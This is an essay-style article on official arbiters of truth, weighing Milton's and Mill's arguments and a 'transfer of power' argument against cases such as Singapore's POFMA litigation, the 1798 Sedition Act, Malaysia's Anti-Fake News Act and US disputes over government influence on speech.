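# Official arbiters of truth and the marketplace-of-ideas argument against them

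## What an official arbiter of truth is

An official arbiter of truth is a person or body whose rulings on what is true affect what others may say, see or be told. Courts, government ministries and social media companies can fill this role, as can AI developers when they decide which answers a model should treat as correct. Philosophers, judges and politicians have argued for centuries over whether anyone should have this authority. The best-known objection, the marketplace-of-ideas argument, is that open competition between claims finds the truth better than an authority does.

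A dispute in Singapore illustrates what such a ruling involves. In June 2019 the Singapore Democratic Party, a small opposition party, published an article that mentioned "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched". PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians, and "retrenched" means laid off. Two Facebook posts later linked to the article. On 14 December the Minister for Manpower ordered the party to put a correction notice at the top of the article and both posts by four o'clock the next afternoon. The party had to tell its readers that it had published a false statement of fact, that layoffs were not on a rising trend, and that a government web page held "the correct facts". It complied, then asked the Minister and later the High Court to cancel the orders, but both refused. The Singapore Court of Appeal gave the final ruling in *The Online Citizen Pte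 Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), almost 22 months after the orders were issued.

The party did not dispute the ministry's figures, under which layoffs of local PMETs fell between 2015 and 2018, both in number and as a share of all local PMET employees, but it disputed what its own sentence meant. It said it had drawn on a newspaper report headlined "PMETs make up rising share of retrenched locals", and PMETs' share of retrenched locals can rise while PMET layoffs fall. The High Court judge refused to read "proportion" as "number", but found the sentence false as a claim about the share of PMETs who had lost their jobs. The Court of Appeal upheld the same orders on the reading the judge had rejected, because the article never specified what the proportion was a proportion of, so enough readers would have thought the number was rising.

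The Court of Appeal set aside one part of one order, which concerned a graphic showing "local PMET employment" going down. The Minister had taken "local" to cover citizens and permanent residents, but the court held that readers would have taken it to mean citizens only, so the party had not made the claim that the Minister attributed to it. The court did not find that the graphic was accurate. The news site Mothership (2021) reported the ministry's reply that the claim was "still completely false" for citizens alone.

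### A ladder of powers

The Minister could have done more or less than she did. Truth-setting means issuing rulings on what is true, and it ranges from publishing an opinion to imposing a ban. These measures differ in what they leave the speaker and the audience free to do.

| Power | What the arbiter does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a finding | States its own conclusion | Anyone may ignore it |
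| Labelling | Attaches a verdict to the claim, usually through a platform | The claim stays up beside the verdict |
| Ordering a correction | Makes the speaker carry the verdict | The claim stays up, but the speaker must publish words they may reject |
| Reducing reach | Has a platform show the claim to fewer people | Those who look for the claim can find it; the speaker may not know what happened |
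| Removing | Takes the claim down | The speaker may repeat it elsewhere, if the order allows |
| Punishing | Fines or imprisons the speaker | The audience may already have heard the claim; other speakers take note |
| Licensing in advance | Withholds permission to publish | The audience never learns that there was a claim |

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* covers much of this range. It lets ministers order corrections like the ones above and order speakers to take statements offline. A platform may have to show a correction notice to its users in Singapore, according to *Adopted Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation*, Digital Policy Alert's record of one order under the Act. The Act also sets criminal penalties for some false statements, with up to five years in prison and a $50,000 fine for an individual, according to Global Legal Post's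 *Singapore judge rules burden of proof lies with government*. Advance licensing is older. In 1640s England, a printer needed an official's approval before publishing a book.

An objection to an arbiter's strongest powers may not apply to its weaker ones. For example, an arbiter could be wrong. If it removes a true claim, the public loses the means of discovering the mistake. If it only publishes a mistaken finding, the true claim is still there and a critic can point to it. One of the High Court judges in the Singapore litigation defended correction orders on this ground, since readers can compare the two accounts and judge for themselves. The Singapore Court of Appeal likewise held that a speaker who must post a correction may keep publishing the original.

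The Online Citizen, a news site that had received an order of its own, raised a different objection, that the order forced it to defame itself by announcing that it had published a falsehood. This objection applies to a compulsory correction but not to a label that a platform writes in its own name, even though the reader sees much the same words. So a person can consistently oppose a ministry that deletes posts and support a national statistics office that publishes figures contradicting them. The lower steps can still do harm, because a published finding has much more force when every large platform has agreed to act on it than when readers are free to ignore it.

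### True, false and contestable claims

Some claims are contestable, meaning that informed people can disagree about them without either side making an obvious error. In *Liberalism on Truth and Governance*, the philosopher Aaron Ancell treats the roundness of the earth and the occurrence of the Holocaust as beyond reasonable dispute, but holds that reasonable people can dispute many questions about how people ought to live. A contestable question can still have a true answer, but the evidence may be too mixed, or the concepts too vague, for all reasonable people to agree on it.

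The Singapore posts contained both sorts of claim. Statistics can settle whether layoffs rose, once everyone agrees on what to count. The party's larger point was a causal claim, that foreign hiring was pushing Singaporeans out of skilled jobs, and economists can argue about such claims in good faith. The Minister's orders did not name this claim, but a reader who sees "false statement of fact" at the top of a post may well discount the rest of it.

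Singapore's Parliament tried to keep opinion out of the Act, usually abbreviated POFMA, by limiting it to statements that a reasonable person would take as representations of fact. But it defined "false" to include "misleading, whether wholly or in part", which brings much opinion back within the law's scope. The courts broadened that scope further. *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, the Singapore Judiciary's summary of the ruling, explains that a direction can stand even if only one of several reasonable readings of a text is false. The judges reasoned that the law exists to stop falsehoods quickly, and that searching for a single right meaning would defeat that purpose.

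Somebody also has to rule on which claims count as contestable. The Singapore Democratic Party challenged another correction order in *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General*, arguing among other things that its statement was opinion and so lay outside the law. The High Court declined to set the order aside, according to a later judgment on permission to appeal, also named *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General*. To uphold the order, the court had to treat the statement as one of fact.

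An arbiter that promises to rule only on clear cases must still decide which cases are clear, and people disagree about that. An education ministry that told teachers to present the shape of the earth as an open question would mislead pupils without calling any true claim false. A ministry that declared an open research question settled would do the opposite kind of damage. Staying neutral is often right, but it requires a judgment about the evidence, which an arbiter can get wrong.

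### Reliability and the right to bind

People who ask whether an arbiter is legitimate may want to know whether it is reliable, meaning that its rulings tend to be correct. Or they may want to know whether it has the right to bind others, that is, whether those people consented to its authority, can hold it to account, and can appeal its rulings.

Being a reliable judge of the truth does not give anyone the right to impose it. Ancell's example is that even if he should eat more vegetables, the government may not force him to. Liberals apply the same reasoning to religion, and hold that a state may not impose a doctrine even if it is true. An economist with a perfect record on employment statistics would be a better judge of layoffs than most ministers, but would have no right to make a political party post a notice.

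An arbiter can also have the right to rule on what is true without being reliable. The legislature had granted Singapore's Minister for Manpower her power, the highest court found it constitutional, and the party could appeal, but she still misread the graphic. The Attorney-General had argued that a falsehood is a falsehood even before a court rules on it, so a statement that a minister has identified as false gets no constitutional protection. The Singapore Court of Appeal called this untenable and added, "The Minister may, after all, be mistaken." In its view, the statement remains protected speech until a court finds it false. The speaker must still obey the order in the meantime.

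Ancell describes three accounts of where a government's right to act comes from: the consent of the governed, fair democratic procedure, and reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for that right on any of these accounts. Some philosophers, however, argue that democratic institutions owe part of their legitimacy to their tendency to find the truth. On that view, a good record of finding the truth strengthens an institution's claim to authority but doesn't establish it.

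Accountability also comes in degrees, and much depends on technical-sounding details such as who bears the burden of proof. The High Court judge who heard the party's case had placed the burden on the Minister, partly because a speaker usually has less information and less money than a ministry. The Court of Appeal moved it to the speaker, Malay Mail (2021) reported, because the law presumes that officials acted properly and because people could otherwise bring baseless challenges and leave the Minister to prove her case each time. Putting the burden on the speaker makes an appeal a weaker safeguard, particularly when the state holds most of the data and the disputed claim is an opposition party's criticism of the government.

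### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness means saying only what is true, and honesty means saying only what one believes. A pharmacist who reads out the wrong dose from a misprinted leaflet, with no reason to doubt it, is honest but not truthful. The difference matters for arbiters because judging her honesty requires knowing what she believed, while judging her truthfulness requires knowing the right dose, which somebody has to settle.

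Singapore's law applies the standard of truth, so a minister may send a correction order to a person who had no reason to think the statement was false. The Online Citizen had reported a Malaysian group's allegation that prison officers in Singapore kicked a condemned man's neck to break it if the rope snapped during a hanging. The site named the group and said it had asked the government for comment, but the judges held that a neutral report of a false allegation still communicates the allegation, and that the site's own beliefs were irrelevant.

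### The market metaphor and three positions

The marketplace-of-ideas argument is older than the market metaphor. John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* in 1644 against the licensing of books, and trusted truth to beat falsehood in an open contest. He objected to treating truth and understanding as "wares" that anyone could monopolise. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can be certain that the opinion they silence is false. The economic comparison came from US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who dissented in 1919 when the court upheld the convictions of a group of leafleteers in *Abrams v. United States*. Holmes wrote of "free trade in ideas" and held that the best test of truth was a thought's power to win acceptance in "the competition of the market". None of the three used the phrase "marketplace of ideas", but Justice William O. Douglas wrote of the "market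 place of ideas" in a 1953 opinion.

The metaphor also reached Singapore, where the Court of Appeal cited earlier judgments to the effect that society gains nothing from false statements, so the case for open competition might not extend to them. That may be right about statements already known to be false, but it does little to settle who should decide which statements are false.

Opponents of official arbiters argue that nobody knows enough to be trusted with the power to silence others, and that this power will pass to whoever governs next. Defenders of institutions that settle facts reply that courts, elections and public health cannot work unless some body can end factual disputes. People who take a middle view accept that societies need shared findings, but would spread the work of reaching them among many people and bodies that can correct one another.

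## The argument that no authority knows enough

In 1641 the English Parliament abolished Star Chamber, a royal court that had controlled printing, and became the country's censor. It appointed twenty licensers to approve books, according to Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech*. In an order of June 1643, which Fordham University reproduces, Parliament complained that its earlier measures had done little to stop "false forged, scandalous, seditious, libellous, and unlicensed" papers. John Milton addressed his attack on licensing to this Parliament, though he praised its other work.

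### Who would be fit to license?

Defenders of book licensing feared that bad books would infect their readers. Milton replied in *Areopagitica* that the learned usually pick up errors from books first and then spread them to everyone else. Licensers would have to be learned people, so nobody could trust them unless they had "the grace of infallibility and uncorruptedness".

Milton also doubted that the state could recruit good licensers. Anyone who decides whether a book may exist ought to be unusually studious and judicious, but such a person would hate to spend every day reading bad manuscripts in barely legible handwriting. He claimed that the current licensers already wanted to be rid of the job, and he expected their successors to be "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". Even an able licenser would not help much, because his commission obliged him to pass only what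 most people already accepted.

Attracting able people to the job would solve the recruitment problem but not the problem with the official's mandate. An official whose duty is to protect accepted opinion will reject a true but novel claim, however clever he is. Milton thought that a new truth often looks less plausible at first than many errors do, because custom shapes what people find plausible. He had visited Galileo, whom the Inquisition held prisoner for his astronomy.

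Milton wanted Parliament to tolerate disagreements, but in effect only those among Protestants. He would not tolerate "popery", because he believed it destroyed all other religions and civil authority, and he thought no law could permit what was absolutely impious or evil. He also approved of an earlier order that made printers register their names, and wrote that if a book then proved mischievous or libellous, "the fire and the executioner" were the best remedy.

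Punishing a book only after it appears has some logic, since readers can then see what the authorities condemned and judge for themselves. But a judge who condemns a book as impious can be wrong in the same way as a licenser, and Milton did not explain why anyone should trust the judge more.

### Mill's argument in five steps

John Stuart Mill extended the objection to any authority that silences an opinion, before or after publication, even if the whole public supports it. His argument in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* goes roughly as follows:

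1. An opinion that somebody wants to silence is true, false or partly true.
2. If it is true, silencing it denies people the chance to exchange an error for a truth. The censor believes that it is false, but he is fallible and can't rule this out.
3. If it is partly true, silencing it removes something that the accepted opinion lacks.
4. If it is false, silencing it weakens people's grasp of the truth that it contradicts.
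5. So silencing an opinion always costs something.

To support the second step, Mill pointed out that every age has held opinions that later ages found false or even absurd. He observed that most people know they can be wrong but take no precautions against it, and trust whatever the people around them agree on. The same causes that make a man an Anglican in London, he remarked, would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

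Mill thought partly true opinions were the most common. In the eighteenth century, educated people admired civilisation and progress, and Rousseau attacked both. Mill thought they were closer to the truth than Rousseau was, but that Rousseau saw something they had missed about the value of a simple life. The Singapore article about layoffs might be another example, since one reading of its disputed sentence may have been true.

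The fourth step would count even against an arbiter that never made a mistake. Mill argued that people who never hear a belief challenged forget the reasons for it, eventually forget what it means, and hold it as "dead dogma". He wanted them to hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, because a teacher who doesn't will present it weakly. He made an exception for mathematics, where there is nothing to say for the wrong side.

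This is the weakest part of the argument. Mill accepted that more questions will be settled as knowledge grows, and he thought this was good on balance. He hoped teachers would find a substitute for real opponents, though he thought it would be hard to create one and absurd to turn away real opponents who volunteered. But many falsehoods give readers no opposing case to think through. A statistician, for example, can explain the true unemployment figure perfectly well without an invented one.

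### What a censor assumes

Mill called all silencing of discussion an "assumption of infallibility". A censor could reply that he knows he makes mistakes but is confident about this case. Mill objected to "the undertaking to decide that question for others" without letting them hear the other side, not to confidence itself, however strong.

Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on Mill, explains why silencing an opinion indefinitely assumes infallibility. The censor claims to be a better judge than the people who will face the question later, who may have more evidence. Only an infallible judge would be entitled to bind them. On this reading, even a censor who is modest about his own abilities assumes infallibility.

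Mill argued that a censor who promises to silence only what is certainly false must still judge what is certain, and does so after hearing only one side. People can also disagree about whether an opinion is harmful, and the answer often depends on whether the opinion is true. A censor who claims to forbid opinions only because they are harmful, without taking a view on their truth, will therefore often have to judge their truth anyway.

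Mill's strongest example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the most just and thoughtful ruler of his time. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he believed their religion would pull Roman society apart. Mill challenged anyone who wanted to punish opinions to claim to be wiser than Marcus. The example shows that an intelligent and well-meaning censor can make a terrible mistake. It does not show how often such censors do, and people remember the persecutors of Socrates and Jesus better than they remember officials who suppressed nonsense.

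### Truth can lose

Samuel Johnson argued that persecution does truth no harm, because truth always survives it. Mill called this one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He wrote that the authorities put down at least twenty outbreaks of the Reformation before Luther, and that Spain and Italy later rooted out Protestantism. He thought truth's only advantage was that people tend to rediscover it over the centuries, until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it.

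Milton was more hopeful and asked who had ever known Truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". He was writing about open debate and Mill about persecution, so both could be right. But Mill also expected less from open debate than Milton did. He thought free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn and mainly benefits calmer bystanders who listen to both sides.

Rossi (2020), in *In Defense of Mill*, concludes that Mill's case depends on speakers mostly saying what they believe, so critics don't refute it by objecting that good ideas often lose. Propagandists often say things they don't believe, and some only want to confuse people until they give up on politics. Rossi therefore thinks a follower of Mill need not protect propaganda.

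This is only partly convincing. Mill trusted human judgment because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. His argument does depend on discussion improving beliefs at least slowly, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment. Rossi's exception would also require somebody to decide which speakers are sincere. Mill thought people misrepresent facts and opponents in good faith so often that the law should not try to punish it.

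### Acting on beliefs that may be wrong

Mill raised an objection to this argument himself. Governments collect taxes and fight wars on the basis of beliefs that could be false, so if fallibility is a reason not to silence people, it seems to be a reason not to do anything else either. He answered that relying on a belief because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, is different from relying on it in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. People are entitled to act on a belief, he argued, only because others are completely free to contradict it.

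Suppose a health ministry believes a town's water is contaminated and shuts off the supply. It can be fairly confident because any chemist who doubts the result can test the water and publish the findings. If the ministry then bans the publication of contrary tests, it loses much of its reason to rely on its belief, even though the belief hasn't changed. A bad tax, by contrast, leaves the people who pay it free to complain and show that it is doing damage.

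The answer works well against a total ban on dissent, but its implications for smaller restrictions are less clear. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, observes that Mill seems to move between claiming that free discussion is necessary for knowledge and claiming that it merely helps people gain it. If complete freedom is necessary, any restriction removes the right to rely on a belief. If it only helps, a narrow restriction makes a belief somewhat less secure, and a government could have good reasons to accept that.

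The second claim is more plausible. A ban on advertising quack cures leaves the medical journals open to anyone with evidence, and doctors can still rely on what the journals report. For the same reason, Mill's answer is weaker against a correction order like Singapore's, which leaves the article up, than against an order to take it down.

### How far Mill's conclusion reaches

Mill accepted more limits on speech than his reputation suggests, and Turner collects several from across his writings. Mill thought the state could punish someone for telling an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a newspaper should be free to print the same claim. He also supported restrictions on private libel, even when the allegation is true, and allowed for exceptions in "moments of panic".

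Macleod explains how such limits fit with a chapter that seems to allow none. He reads the chapter as a set of rules for discussion, which aims at knowledge. People also value other things, and sometimes those matter more. Experiments on human beings might produce a lot of knowledge, for example, but it doesn't follow that anyone should permit them. Macleod also thinks the chapter protects only the discussion of claims that can be true or false. It therefore protects a political argument, and even a satirical cartoon that helps people think about a policy, but not burning a flag. On this reading the chapter applies directly to official arbiters of truth, because they rule on such claims. They could still defend a ruling by showing that something else, such as public safety, mattered more than the knowledge lost.

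Scholars also disagree about why Mill wanted society to leave discussion alone. Dale Miller, whose view Turner summarises, thinks that for Mill discussion rarely harms anyone without their consent, so society mostly has no authority over it. Turner and Macleod think Mill knew speech could do harm but judged that the benefits of free discussion always outweigh it. If they are right, his conclusion depends on the facts, and Turner expects Mill would have taken contrary evidence seriously.

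### Fallible dissenters and the cost of errors

Dissenters are fallible too, and usually more so than the experts they disagree with. Most people who announce a new theory of disease are wrong. The public is not obviously a better judge, since Mill himself thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge any question that isn't self-evident. So everyone's fallibility doesn't establish who should have final authority.

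A defender of Mill can reply that a dissenter's mistakes are easier to correct than a censor's, because everyone else can still answer the dissenter, while the censor has silenced the people who would have corrected him. But the answer may come too late. A parent may refuse a treatment because of a false rumour and learn the truth only when it can no longer help the child. Whether silencing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the arbiter suppresses true claims or permits false ones, and on how much damage each kind of mistake does.

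Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 unorthodox claims are true and 950 are false. An arbiter silences every claim it judges false, and it correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. It therefore silences 855 falsehoods and 5 truths. If all falsehoods do equal damage and all truths are equally valuable, silencing does more good than harm only if losing a truth is less than 855 ÷ 5 = 171 times as bad as letting a falsehood circulate.

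| Arbiter | Falsehoods silenced | Truths silenced | Correct rulings | Silencing pays if a lost truth costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 90% of both | 855 | 5 | 90% | 171 circulating falsehoods |
| Misjudges half of the true claims | 855 | 25 | 88% | about 34 circulating falsehoods |
| Silences everything | 950 | 50 | 95% | 19 circulating falsehoods |

The threshold of 171 is the product of two ratios. There are 19 false claims for every true one, and the arbiter is 9 times as likely to silence a false claim as a true one. A threshold this high seems to favour the arbiter, since it would be hard for most truths to meet, but it depends on the share of claims that are true. If a quarter were true, the first ratio would fall from 19 to 3 and the threshold from 171 to 27.

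The second ratio may also be too generous. An arbiter could easily do worse on true unorthodox claims than on false ones, because it may reject both for contradicting what it already believes. Milton expected licensers to make this mistake. If the arbiter misjudges half of the true claims, the threshold drops to about 34, although its overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points. An arbiter that silenced all 1,000 claims without reading them would be right 95% of the time and would lose every true one. A high accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that an arbiter is safe to obey, and only measurement can show what mistakes a real one makes.

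Silencing also makes those mistakes harder to find. In the first row of the table, the 5 silenced truths are mixed in with 855 silenced falsehoods, and nobody may publicly argue for any of them. The 95 falsehoods the arbiter missed still circulate, so anyone can point to them and complain. The arbiter will hear mostly that it is too lenient and will be tempted to become stricter.

The table also omits claims that nobody dares to make. Mill worried about intelligent but timid people who never follow an idea through for fear of where it might lead. An arbiter's records would not include their ideas.

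### Agreement that comes too early

Researchers can abandon a true idea even when no one censors it. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman discusses research on the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors in the early twentieth century suspected bacteria. In 1954 a large study failed to find any in stomach tissue, and most researchers dropped the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

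Zollman built a mathematical model of this sort of failure. Each scientist in it chooses between two methods, such as two treatments for a disease, without knowing which works better. In every round, each scientist uses the method that looks better so far, sees how often it succeeds, and shares the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates their beliefs using the rules of probability. If the better method has a run of bad luck and everyone abandons it, nobody collects the new evidence that could change their minds.

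When all the scientists are connected to each other, one misleading batch of results reaches the whole group at once. When each has only a few connections, some of them keep using the better method for longer, and the group more often ends up with the right answer, though it takes longer. Zollman found that a well-connected group also did better if its members began with strong opinions and were slow to change their minds. Disagreement helped when it lasted long enough for the group to test both methods and then ended, but a group with both few connections and stubborn members did badly because its members could go on disagreeing indefinitely.

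This supports Mill's view that dissenters are useful even when most people have good reasons to disagree with them. It fits the marketplace metaphor less well, because the free flow of information causes the trouble in Zollman's model.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general the result was in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran similar models under a wider range of conditions and found that fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and only a small difference between the two methods. In easier conditions, the well-connected groups were just as reliable and faster.

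Neither paper includes an official arbiter or anyone who lies. But an arbiter that announces an answer early and persuades everyone to stop testing the alternative could have much the same effect as one misleading study that reaches every scientist at once. If the models are a guide, the danger is greatest where the evidence is thin and the differences are small, and these conditions are often what make a claim contestable.

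## The argument that the power passes to the next holder

Suppose a country finds an official who knows enough to do the job, corrects only clear falsehoods, admits her mistakes and ignores her party's interests. According to the transfer argument, people would still have a reason to refuse her the power to decide what is true, because the power will remain after she leaves. Her successor will inherit her staff, her legal authority and the public's habit of trusting the office, and may use them to protect a party or an industry.

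People who create such a power can choose only its first holder, so they should judge it by everyone who is likely to hold it. The argument still applies if the first holder has a perfect record. That record may even make things worse, because people would be more likely to believe the first lie from an office that had been right for twenty years.

People can accept the argument without agreeing on who the bad successor would be. Supporters of two rival parties may each think only their own side is honest, and both can conclude that neither should build a power the other will eventually control. The argument applies to AI systems as well as ministries. A chatbot's owner can change its answers, and a government that requires AI systems to tell the truth leaves its successor to decide what the truth is.

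### "Any government"

Dry's *The First Amendment Freedoms, Civil Peace and the Quest for Truth* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who separated doubts about human judgment from a deeper doubt about "the motives and abilities of those to whom we grant political power". Schauer's distrust covers whoever is in office now. The transfer argument assumes less, because it can be made even if the present holder is honest and able.

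In *Does free speech ‘inevitably’ lead towards truth?*, Strossen and Lukianoff cite the law professor Melville Nimmer, who asked in 1984 what the alternative is if winning acceptance in open competition isn't the best test of an idea. He answered that it could only be acceptance by some group narrower than the public. A further premise of the transfer argument is that the group's membership changes, often after an election that the losers expected to win.

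Justice Robert Jackson gave the idea its best-known legal form in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). West Virginia required schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance, and Jehovah's Witnesses objected on religious grounds. Jackson wrote for the US Supreme Court that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or other matters of opinion, or force citizens to confess their faith in it. Because the rule binds all officials equally, applying it doesn't require judging whether the current ones are good or bad.

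Jackson also warned that as a government presses harder for unity, people fight more bitterly over "whose unity it shall be". An office that can define orthodoxy is worth capturing, so creating it may attract people who would misuse it. *Barnette* concerned opinions and compulsory professions of faith, however, so it has little bearing on an official who publishes layoff figures. It is more relevant to an order that makes a speaker publish the official's verdict as a correction.

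Two years later, in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Court overturned a contempt ruling against a union leader who had urged Texas workers to join a union before he had obtained the organiser's card that state law required. Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the country's founders "did not trust any government to separate the true from the false for us". He accepted that a state could forbid people to practise medicine without a licence, but he did not think it could criminalise urging others to follow or reject a school of medical thought.

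The justices divided over a simpler falsehood in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, and a federal law made that a crime. Six justices struck the law down but disagreed on the reasons.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, said that the remedy for false speech is true speech. He worried that if the government could punish this lie, it could list other subjects on which lying was a crime, and he saw no clear limit to that list. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, thought a narrower law might survive. He feared that prosecutors might enforce this one selectively, charging a pacifist who pretended to be a war hero but not people with more popular politics who told the same lie.

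Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues would have upheld the law, reasoning that military records settle who won a medal and that the lie had no value. Yet his dissent contains the most direct statement of the transfer argument in the case. He wrote that "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on history, philosophy, the social sciences and other matters of public concern, even where scholars broadly agree, partly because the state could use the power for political ends. All three opinions treated the danger as real, but they disagreed about whether it extends to claims that anyone can check against a list of medal winners.

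### When the grant is worth the risk

The argument is easier to assess as a condition. Let p be the chance that a given holder is hostile, meaning that they use the power for aims other than accuracy. Let B be the benefit of the power under a good holder and C the harm it does under a hostile one. Creating the power pays only if

(1 − p)B > pC

If p is 0.4, the left side is 0.6B and the right side is 0.4C. The power then does more harm than good on average if the harm under a hostile holder is more than 1.5 times the benefit under a good one, however well the first holder behaves.

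The main objection is that a hostile government might not need to inherit the power. It could pass its own law, or simply ignore the limits on its authority. If it would manage this with chance q, then the earlier grant is to blame only for the cases in which it would have failed, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)B > p(1 − q)C

When p is 0.4 and q is 0.5, the harm (C) can now be up to 3 times the benefit (B) and still be tolerable. The table gives the highest tolerable ratio of C to B for other values of p and q.

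| Chance that the holder is hostile (p) | Could not create the power alone (q = 0) | Even chance of creating it (q = 0.5) | Would almost certainly create it (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The objection is a good one, but it omits the possibility that a good government could also create the power when it needed it, for example in an epidemic. If its chance of success is also q, the benefit of granting the power in advance shrinks by the same factor as the harm, so the factors cancel and the original condition returns. The objection therefore helps the case for an arbiter only if hostile governments can create such powers more easily than good ones. That may be true, since they have fewer scruples, but anyone who raises the objection has to argue for it.

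The value of q is not fixed either. A government that has to create a power must draft a law and defend it in public, which gives opponents and courts time to act, while a government that inherits the power can use it on its first day. An existing power can also make the next one look normal. A country that already has a ministry issuing corrections may more easily accept one that deletes posts, and in that case the original grant is responsible for some harm that the formula leaves out.

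How long the power lasts also matters. If voters are certain that the first holder is good but think each later one has a 0.4 chance of being hostile, they can accept a power that lasts two terms as long as a hostile holder would do no more than 4 times as much harm as a good one would do good. Over ten terms, that limit falls to about 1.8 times. Trust in today's official is therefore a fair reason to grant the power until she leaves office, but a poor reason to make it permanent.

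None of these quantities is easy to measure, so the formula is mainly useful for showing what people disagree about. Someone who fears a ministry of truth may think p is high or C is enormous, and someone who wants one may think q is close to 1. Either can also lower C by asking for a weaker power, such as the power to publish findings instead of jailing speakers.

### Two laws and the elections that followed them

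The US Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the President with intent to defame them. The penalty was up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $2,000. President John Adams's Federalist party passed the Act, and prosecutors used it chiefly against the opposition Republicans and their newspapers. Matthew Lyon, a Vermont congressman jailed under the Act, won re-election while in prison.

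Under the law, defendants could escape conviction by proving that what they had written was true, a safeguard that English law lacked at the time. It did not help them much, because many of the charges concerned opinions about Adams, which nobody could prove, and Federalist judges presided over the trials.

The Act did not protect the Vice President, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition. It expired on 3 March 1801, the last full day of Adams's term. These terms were probably deliberate. The Federalists seem to have understood that the transfer argument applied to them, and they wrote a law that no Republican president would inherit.

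Jefferson won the election and pardoned those convicted under the Sedition Act. But in 1803 a Republican prosecutor in New York charged a Federalist editor, Harry Croswell, with libelling Jefferson. The Sedition Act's expiry date had kept Republicans from using it, but the prosecutor used the state's older common law of libel, which was harsher. The trial judge did not let Croswell defend himself by proving that what he had printed was true. The episode supports both the transfer argument and the objection to it.

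Control of Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act passed to a new government within weeks. Prime Minister Najib Razak's government passed the Act in April 2018, a month before a general election. It set penalties of up to six years in prison for news that was "wholly or partly false". During the campaign, the police used the Act to open an investigation into the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, who had claimed that someone sabotaged his plane.

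Mahathir then won the election and gained control of a law that had threatened him. His coalition tried to abolish it. The lower house voted for repeal in August 2018, but Najib's allies still had a majority in the Senate and blocked the bill, so the lower house had to pass it again in October 2019. The party that wrote the law therefore tried to keep it even while its opponents were in government.

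The protection that repeal gave did not last. In March 2021 another Malaysian government, ruling under a state of emergency with Parliament suspended, issued an ordinance making it a crime to spread false news about Covid-19 or the emergency. In the formula's terms, q turned out to be high in Malaysia, since a government that wanted the power got it without a vote.

### Powers that no rival has inherited

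The power created by Singapore's falsehoods law, POFMA, has never passed from one party to another. Lawrence Wong succeeded Lee Hsien Loong as prime minister in May 2024, but both belong to the People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959. Its ministers have used the power against the opposition Singapore Democratic Party. Supporters of the law can point to its appeals process, and critics can reply that a governing party that expects to stay in office has little reason to worry about what a successor would do. The party's long rule also makes it impossible to tell how much of its restraint comes from the law and how much from its own choices.

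The US Department of Homeland Security announced the Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022. The department said the board would coordinate its own work on disinformation and have no authority over what Americans said. Critics called it a Ministry of Truth. The department paused the board after three weeks and closed it in August, before anyone could see how it would operate. If it had survived, Donald Trump's appointees would have taken it over in January 2025, and many of the people who defended it in 2022 would presumably have changed their minds.

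Officials can also influence what people may say without having any formal power to do so. Under President Joe Biden, federal officials contacted social media companies about posts on Covid-19 and elections. Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued, arguing that the officials had pushed the companies into removing lawful speech. Sperry (2023) discussed the case in *The Marketplace of Ideas* while it was still in progress. He does not object to officials telling a platform what they believe to be true, or to a platform choosing to remove posts, because a platform that gets things wrong has competitors. But he argues that when officials coerce the platform, their own ignorance and bias "face no check".

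In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing because they had not tied their injuries closely enough to the officials' actions. It therefore did not decide whether the officials' persuasion had become coercion. A month earlier, in a case about the National Rifle Association, the Court had held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech, but it left open how that rule applies to a stream of emails and phone calls. That question was still unsettled when the next administration took office. On his first day, Trump signed an order telling federal officials not to abridge lawful speech, but any later president can revoke it.

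### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The clearest recent handover involved the weakest power, publishing a finding. For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, told parents on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it replaced the page. Koda reported for CNN that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, directed the change.

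In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC rejected its earlier position as "not an evidence-based claim" and argued that research had not yet ruled out a role for infant vaccines in autism. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) cites newspaper reports that the agency's career staff had no part in the change.

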